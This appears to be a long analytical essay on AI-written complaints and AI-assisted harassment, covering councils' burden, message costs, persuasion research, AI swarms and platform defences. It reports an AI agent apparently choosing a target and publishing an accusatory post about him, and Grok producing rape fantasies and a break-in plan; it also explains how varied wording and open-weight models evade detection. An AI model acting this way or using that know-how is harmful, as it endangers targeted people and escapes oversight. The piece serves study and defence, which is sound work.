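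AI-written complaints burden people who had no part in the decision to use a chatbot. Deborah Evans, who represents council lawyers, told the Guardian that a typical complaint to a council used to be about two pages long and that most are now about ten times as long. Councils get no extra money to read them. Transport for London's record 4,769 information requests in 2025–26 were only 5% above the previous peak, so the growing length and complexity of letters may be a bigger burden than their number. Time spent on these letters also delays other people's complaints.

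AI-written complaints can also harm the people who make them. Chatbots cite foreign laws and invented cases, and a parent may bury a good complaint under bad ones. Haycock warns that someone who misuses AI in a planning appeal may have to pay the other side's costs.

Much of this conflict is over how complaints are written, which institutions can change without excluding anyone. A form with fields for what happened, when, and what the person wants would help both a busy headteacher and a parent who struggles to write. Browne Jacobson's *EdCon2026* advises schools not to assume that a parent who uses AI is acting in bad faith. Schools should reply to the main concerns and say which points fall outside the complaints procedure, which seems fairer than ignoring a letter because of its formatting.

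### What each party can see

A chatbot can judge quite a lot from a single request. If d'Aponte asked for objections from several invented neighbours, the request was openly deceptive and the model should have refused it. A chatbot can also avoid inventing law and ask a parent what they want the school to do, which would have left the deputy head in Kent with much less to read. The Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* tell these platforms not to fabricate cases or encourage vexatious objections, and to prompt users to remove anything they don't understand.

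A model asked to draft a parent's complaint about a cold school lunch can't check whether the lunch was cold, whether the school answered the same complaint last month or whether forty other parents have written to the school. Refusing to write long or angry complaints because they might be vexatious would mostly hurt people with a genuine grievance who are complaining for the first time, so a better default is to write a shorter draft.

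The model's developer can see when an account produces letters in hundreds of people's names. But a campaign company with hundreds of willing supporters would produce the same pattern, and the developer can't check whether the people named agreed to the letters.

Recipients can compare letters, look up earlier correspondence and contact the senders. They can't check everyone, and strict identity checks would put off some honest people. Californian law lets people comment at local meetings under an alias, which protects a tenant who wants to criticise a powerful landlord.

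The company that runs a campaign can best prove that senders consented, because it knows whom it contacted and what they approved. CiviClick could resolve much of the dispute over the 20,000 emails by giving the regulator those records. Clevinger says confidentiality agreements prevent him from explaining how the company found the senders or generated their comments.

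## What automation at scale adds

Volume is the main problem with AI-written complaints, and many people expect it to become the main problem with AI-written harassment too. They fear that language models will make abuse cheaper to produce, spread it further, tailor it more closely to each victim and hide who is behind it. The evidence for lower costs is much stronger than the evidence for the other three effects.

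### The cases side by side

| Target | Who chose the target | What the model wrote | How tailored it was | How it reached people | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Stancil | Users of X | Rape fantasies and a break-in plan | Grok used his posts to guess when he slept | Public replies from Grok's account | xAI halted Grok's text replies and changed its instructions |
| Jane Doe (alleged) | Her former partner | Psychological reports with scores | Closely, from his version of events | He emailed them to her family, colleagues and clients | His arrest |
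| The professor James Florence stalked | Florence | Chat replies in her name | Closely, with her real address | Strangers talked to the chatbots | His arrest, though the harassment continued |
| The women Brett Dadig stalked | Dadig | Encouragement for Dadig | To him, not to the women | He approached the women himself | His prosecution |
| Darren Zhou's former girlfriend | Zhou | Unknown | Unknown | He texted her himself | OpenAI's report, then his arrest |
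| Scott Shambaugh | Probably the agent | A post accusing him of prejudice | Closely, from web searches | The agent's website and a link on GitHub | Nothing; the agent apologised a day later |
| Critics of the Chinese government | Police staff | Edits to progress reports; possibly posts, by other models | Varied | Fake accounts, false reports and visits | Very little; OpenAI banned one user |
| The nightclub Heaven | Aldo d'Aponte | Objections from invented neighbours | To the planning dispute | Letters to the council | His prosecution |
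| School staff | Parents | Long formal complaints | With details from the parents | The official complaints procedure | Schools may stop answering repeats |

Carli Heller is missing from the table because the published accounts don't mention her messages reaching anyone except Anthropic and the police.

A person chose the target in every case except perhaps Shambaugh's. Arrests ended or interrupted most of the stalking, but no chatbot refusal is known to have done either. This comparison is biased against refusals, because someone who gives up after a chatbot refuses to help doesn't appear in court records or the news.

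Most of the cases are also fairly small, so they are weak evidence about what happens when one person can send thousands of messages. Rathbun published one attack, and Doe's former partner allegedly had ChatGPT write dozens of reports.

### The cost of 1,000 messages

Suppose a man wants to send a local councillor 1,000 different messages, each mentioning something about her life. If he spends five minutes on each, he needs about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks of full-time work. Paying someone $15 an hour to write them would cost $1,250.

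Developers charge for model use by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. If each request includes 1,000 tokens of instructions and notes about the councillor, and each message is 200 tokens long (about 150 words), the whole job takes 1 million tokens of input and 200,000 of output.

The 1,000 messages would cost 20 cents with GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model priced at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. They would cost $16 with Anthropic's most capable public model, which is priced at $8 and $40 per million according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Many models also produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and developers usually bill it as output. An extra 1,000 tokens of reasoning per message would raise the totals to 70 cents and $56. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a 40% discount on Luna for eligible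 background requests with an eight-hour deadline, so the man could save money by waiting.

These figures are for a model that complies with every request. If Luna refused nine requests in ten, the man would have to send about 10,000 requests, but he would still pay only about $2. The refusals could still help expose him, because 10,000 requests for abuse of the same councillor should be easy to detect through account monitoring. He would avoid that risk by running an open-weight model on his own computer.

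He also has to deliver the messages. Posting them by hand would take him more than eight hours at 30 seconds each. An agent could do this for him, but only if it had accounts to post from and the platform didn't close them.

The time saved matters much less to a large organisation. The Chinese police programme's 300 operators reported in one province could write the same 1,000 messages by hand in 17 minutes. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, an older essay about social media, argues that generative AI reduces bad actors' costs without giving them new capabilities. That seems largely right for those operators. For a man working alone, however, cutting the work from two weeks to one day could determine whether he runs the campaign at all.

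Automation probably makes the most difference to people who are angry enough to spend an evening on harassment but not two weeks. The most obsessive stalkers, such as Billy Counterman and Florence, harassed their targets for years without it.

### Why followers matter more than text

Producing messages easily doesn't guarantee that people will read them. OpenAI's February 2026 report includes a natural experiment from an operation OpenAI calls "Fish Food", which is connected to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. One user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

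| | Most-viewed tweet | Least-viewed tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Over 150,000 | 57 |
| Account's followers in January 2026 | Over 600,000 | 827 |

The same model wrote all six in one batch, so the use of AI can't explain why one did so much better than another. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers was the more likely cause.

The figures support this, though follower counts don't explain the whole difference. The more successful account had about 725 times as many followers, but its tweet got at least 2,600 times as many views. That is between three and four times as many views per follower, which could come from better wording, better timing or X's recommendation system. Six tweets are also a small sample, and the texts were not identical. A cleaner test would post the same words from both accounts.

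Automated accounts can extend their reach by attracting followers. Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026) describes "fox8", a network of over a thousand bots that researchers found on X in 2023. The bots promoted cryptocurrency scams and held realistic conversations with one another and with real users. These conversations led X's algorithm to show their posts to more people, and the bots gained significant numbers of followers.

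A harasser can also reach the target's audience by replying to her posts. OpenAI's report describes a network that defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina. After the Argentinian edition of *Rolling Stone* published an unflattering article about him, the network's accounts left AI-written criticism of the magazine under its posts about music. Anyone who opened the comments could see it, however few followers the accounts had. One reader replied "eh????" to a comment under a post about a musician, so the criticism didn't necessarily convince the people who saw it.

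A person doesn't need followers to send threats. Chinese operators reportedly sent threatening terrorist images in private messages, and the man could send all 1,000 messages straight to the councillor's inbox.

### Whether personal details make messages more effective

Several studies have found that language models are more persuasive when given information about the person they are addressing. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's messages on topics including consumer products and climate action had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile.

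*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people debated social and political questions with another person or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 had details such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the participant moved towards its position were about 81% higher than with a human opponent. Without these details, its advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

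Much larger experiments found only a small benefit from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed politics with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation. The researchers tested three methods of personalisation. All three gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and two also involved training on nine further facts about each person, such as age and party.

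Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. Having a conversation instead of reading a single 200-word message added about three points.

Hackenburg and colleagues probably give the better estimate of how much personalisation helps political arguments, because they compared personalised and ordinary conversations directly and had many more participants. Salvi and colleagues mainly compared GPT-4 with people, which shows less about what the personal details contributed. The two results are compatible if personal details help a little in most conversations and more in a few.

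We can't learn much about intimidation from either result. Someone who threatens the councillor wants her to be afraid, whether or not she agrees with him, and naming her daughter's school could frighten her, as in the tenant's note to his landlord. The experiments used facts such as age and political views, which rarely frighten people. The participants had also volunteered, could leave, and knew that nobody would turn up at their homes.

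Personal details could therefore matter far more in a threat than in a political argument. Since it would be unethical to threaten people in an experiment, researchers could ask victims which messages frightened them most, or compare real messages with what the victims did next, such as changing their route to work.

The persuasion studies are more relevant to smears. Doe's former partner allegedly sent his reports to her clients and colleagues, presumably to convince them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but the methods that increased persuasion also made the claims less accurate. A long report full of specific accusations might be more persuasive for the same reason, although the experiments covered political issues, not the character of a private individual.

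In the cases so far, users supplied most of the personal details, though Grok and Rathbun found the details online. OpenAI found a more deliberate example, in which people probably in China uploaded screenshots of an American's LinkedIn profile and had ChatGPT write a flattering email about consulting work. There was no sign that any of the operation's targets replied, but the method would suit someone who wants to harass a person they know nothing about.

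### How varied wording hides a single attacker

Platforms can catch simple spam by looking for copies. One way is to break each message into overlapping three-word sequences, then divide the number of sequences two messages share by the number of distinct sequences across the two. The score ranges from 0 for messages that share no sequences to 1 for identical messages.

For instance, a harasser might write "Everyone in this town knows you took the money" and then replace "town" with "village". Each version has seven three-word sequences, and they share four of the ten distinct ones, so the score is 0.4, which is still suspiciously high for messages supposedly written by two strangers. But if a model rewrites the accusation as "So where did the charity's cash go?", the score falls to 0, even though the claim is the same.

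Courts in harassment cases look for a course of conduct, which is harder to show when one man's messages come from many accounts. If he sends a councillor 200 messages from one account, she can show the police a clear pattern. If he sends a differently worded message from each of 200 accounts, she seems to have 200 critics who each wrote once, and the police need evidence from the platforms to connect the accounts.

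Abuse that seems to come from a crowd can also hurt more, because the target may believe that her whole town has turned against her. Jonas Kunst, a communication researcher, told Live Science that people tend to give weight to what most others seem to think (*Next-generation AI 'swarms' will invade social media by mimicking human behavior*). Bystanders may join in for the same reason.

"Fish Food" shows a basic version of this. OpenAI found four Telegram posts from one AI-written batch on four different channels. Two of the posts quoted two of the others, so a reader could have mistaken them for independent agreement. In the network that defended Rudnev, each fake account had instructions to post 20 times a day. Software can keep up that pace more easily than people can, as Rathbun's 59 hours of continuous activity suggest.

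Automation also makes it easier to deny responsibility. A harasser can say the automated accounts aren't his, and an agent's owner can say the agent acted on its own. Genuine critics may also be harder to believe. If voters expect bots to imitate crowds, a politician who receives 400 angry letters from real constituents can dismiss them as fake.

### AI swarms and the doubts about them

The most detailed warning comes from Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which the journal *Science* published in January 2026. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that:

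- keep lasting identities and memories;
- work towards the same goals while varying their tone and content;
- adapt to people's reactions as they happen;
- need little human supervision;
- can operate on several platforms.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that such a swarm could cheaply harass journalists, politicians, academics or dissidents with thousands of personas, each adapting to the target's replies. By the time a platform worked out that the critics were not real, the target might already have left public life. This is plausible because each of the necessary abilities already exists in some form. Rathbun, for example, researched a target, wrote about him and watched for a response. But Rathbun was only one agent, and Schroeder and colleagues describe their account as conditional.

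Nobody has publicly documented a swarm of this kind harassing a person. In October 2026, some members of the same team reviewed the evidence again in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) and found no clear sign of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying local knowledge, accounts and strategy while models supply volume, translation and varied wording. The Chinese police programme, as its user described it, already looked like this.

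A successful swarm would look like ordinary people, so the lack of examples is weaker evidence than it seems. But researchers looking for cases have few to study. Matias (2026), who studies online communities, asked on social media in November whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment, and mentioned only Shambaugh's case. Matias expected both deliberate and unintended harassment by agents to become more common.

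Simon and Altay, by contrast, call current concerns about AI and public opinion "overblown in light of the available evidence" in *Generative AI and elections*. In a longer essay, *Don't Panic Yet* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that generative AI did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that many people had predicted. They point out that persuading large numbers of people is hard and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

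They wrote this before the *Science* article appeared, but the article cites some evidence that supports their view. In a study of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits of such human-run campaigns, but this is still a prediction.

The sceptics' argument applies less well to harassment, because a harasser has to influence only one person, who will probably read every message about her. A councillor could resign because of a swarm too crude to change an election.

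### What victims report

The UN Women survey of women in public life, conducted from August to November 2025, offers some evidence of how widely AI is already used in harassment. Of the 558 women who answered the question on AI-assisted violence, about 133 (24%) told Posetti and colleagues that they had experienced it. The share varied by profession.

| Group | Share reporting AI-assisted violence | Women who answered |
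|---|---|---|
| Writers and other public communicators | 30% | 119 |
| Human rights defenders and activists | 28% | 309 |
| Journalists and media workers | 19% | 314 |

Women could belong to more than one group. The survey reached women in 119 countries, but its results don't generalise because of how it recruited them, and women who had suffered abuse may have been more willing to take part.

It is also unclear what the women meant by AI. In a second report, from April 2026, Posetti and colleagues found that 6% had been targeted with deepfakes or other manipulated images, which would be roughly 40 women. Even if all of them were among the 133, more than 90 women meant some other use of AI. Some may have meant AI-written messages or bots, but neither report gives a separate figure for text.

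The result is fairly good evidence that many of these women believe AI already plays a significant role in online violence. UN Women goes further and calls it strong evidence that AI does play such a role. The survey doesn't show that AI increased the number of attacks, because it has no earlier figure for AI-assisted violence and did not compare the effects of that violence with those of other abuse.

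About 24% of the women said they had been diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression in connection with online violence of any kind, and 13% reported post-traumatic stress disorder. To avoid abuse, 41% censored themselves on social media and 19% did so at work. One journalist said she had left her job because of the pressure and was living on rice porridge.

A quarter of the women had reported online violence to the police, and only 10% of those who did said it had led to charges. More than a quarter of those who reported said that officers were reluctant or refused to investigate. Police who already struggle with these cases would probably struggle more if each complaint involved hundreds of accounts.

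### Limits on accounts

Platforms can now intervene more effectively on accounts than on text, because accounts are harder to produce in bulk. Suppose a platform let each new account reply to only five strangers' posts a day. A harasser would need 200 accounts to post 1,000 replies in one day. If each account cost a dollar, he would pay $200, a thousand times the price of having GPT-6 Luna write the messages.

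These limits would also affect some honest people. A woman who joins a platform to answer lies about herself would soon run out of replies, and a dollar is harder to afford in some countries than in others. The platform could relax the limit as an account ages, but harassers could then create accounts months in advance or buy old ones.

Identity checks are stricter but riskier. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of internet users have no official identification, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers may be in danger if a platform knows their names. The *Science* article suggests letting people post anonymously after an identity check, repeated periodically. This would hide a dissident's identity from other users, but a government might still force the platform to reveal it.

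Account limits would help most against individuals with little money. A police force can pay the fees and may be able to issue the identity documents. Limits on one platform also don't restrict accounts on others, and Florence used accounts on at least 15 websites against one woman.

### Detecting coordinated accounts

Platforms can detect some large networks of fake accounts. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that X identified about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts in August 2026, of which 200 had posted content against AI. The figure doesn't show what share of the bots on X were found, and it also means that someone had managed to run that many accounts there.

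Checking messages one at a time is becoming less useful. Researchers discovered the fox8 botnet largely because its operators carelessly let some bots post ChatGPT's refusals, including its explanation that a request broke OpenAI's content policy. Operators can avoid this mistake by filtering out refusals or using a model that doesn't refuse. The researchers' own bot detector could not tell the accounts from human ones, and neither could models trained to recognise AI-written text.

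A platform can detect artificial campaigns better by combining weak clues. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) inserted AI-written messages into real social media data, scored each message for signs of AI, and then looked for patterns across users, times and topics. The method recovered clear patterns from the artificial campaigns. Applied to posts about the 2024 US presidential election, it indicated growing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity.

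A detector's results for many messages can be fairly reliable together even if each one is uncertain. Suppose a detector flags 60% of AI-written messages and 10% of human-written ones. A flag on one message to a councillor proves little. But if she receives 100 messages and the detector flags 58, it is very unlikely that people wrote them all without AI.

Even then, the platform would know only that many messages came from a model. A hundred parents who each used ChatGPT to complain about the same school would produce a similar result. To distinguish them from one man with a hundred accounts, the platform needs other evidence, such as when the accounts joined, which devices they use and whether they attack the same people every time. Schroeder and colleagues favour looking at behaviour because the platform doesn't have to decide which opinions are true. They also expect attackers to learn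 to imitate real grassroots campaigns.

Platforms may not look very hard for fake accounts, because these can increase the activity figures that bring in advertising. Outside researchers could check the platforms' work, but X ended free academic access to its data in 2023. Schroeder and colleagues recommend independent audits, better access for researchers and prompt notice to people whose accounts a platform flags. Such notice would let a real critic object before the platform silenced her.

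### Tools for the people attacked

Targets can use automation as cheaply as harassers can. Reading all 1,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take the councillor more than eight hours. Under the same assumptions as before, GPT-6 Luna could read them all and give each a 20-token label for about three cents. It could separate threats from insults, group messages that make the same accusation and prepare a list for the police.

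A tool like this could hide the messages from her and keep the originals for a friend or colleague to check. It shouldn't delete them, because one message in the thousand may contain a real plan to hurt her. This would spare her much of the distress without relying entirely on the model's judgement, but the friend or colleague would still have to read a great deal of abuse.

Schroeder and colleagues propose "AI shields", which would label posts that probably came from a swarm and let users hide them. The software could protect users' privacy by scoring posts on their own devices. But attackers could use false reports to get real people labelled as bots, much as the Chinese operators reportedly tried to get Hui Bo's account restricted. A politician could also use a shield to avoid legitimate criticism, though that seems acceptable as long as everyone else can still read it.

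The same feature makes shields less useful against smears. If the councillor hides a false accusation of theft, her neighbours and employer can still see it. She needs the platform to remove the fake accounts, or at least to tell readers that one man may be running all hundred accounts accusing her.
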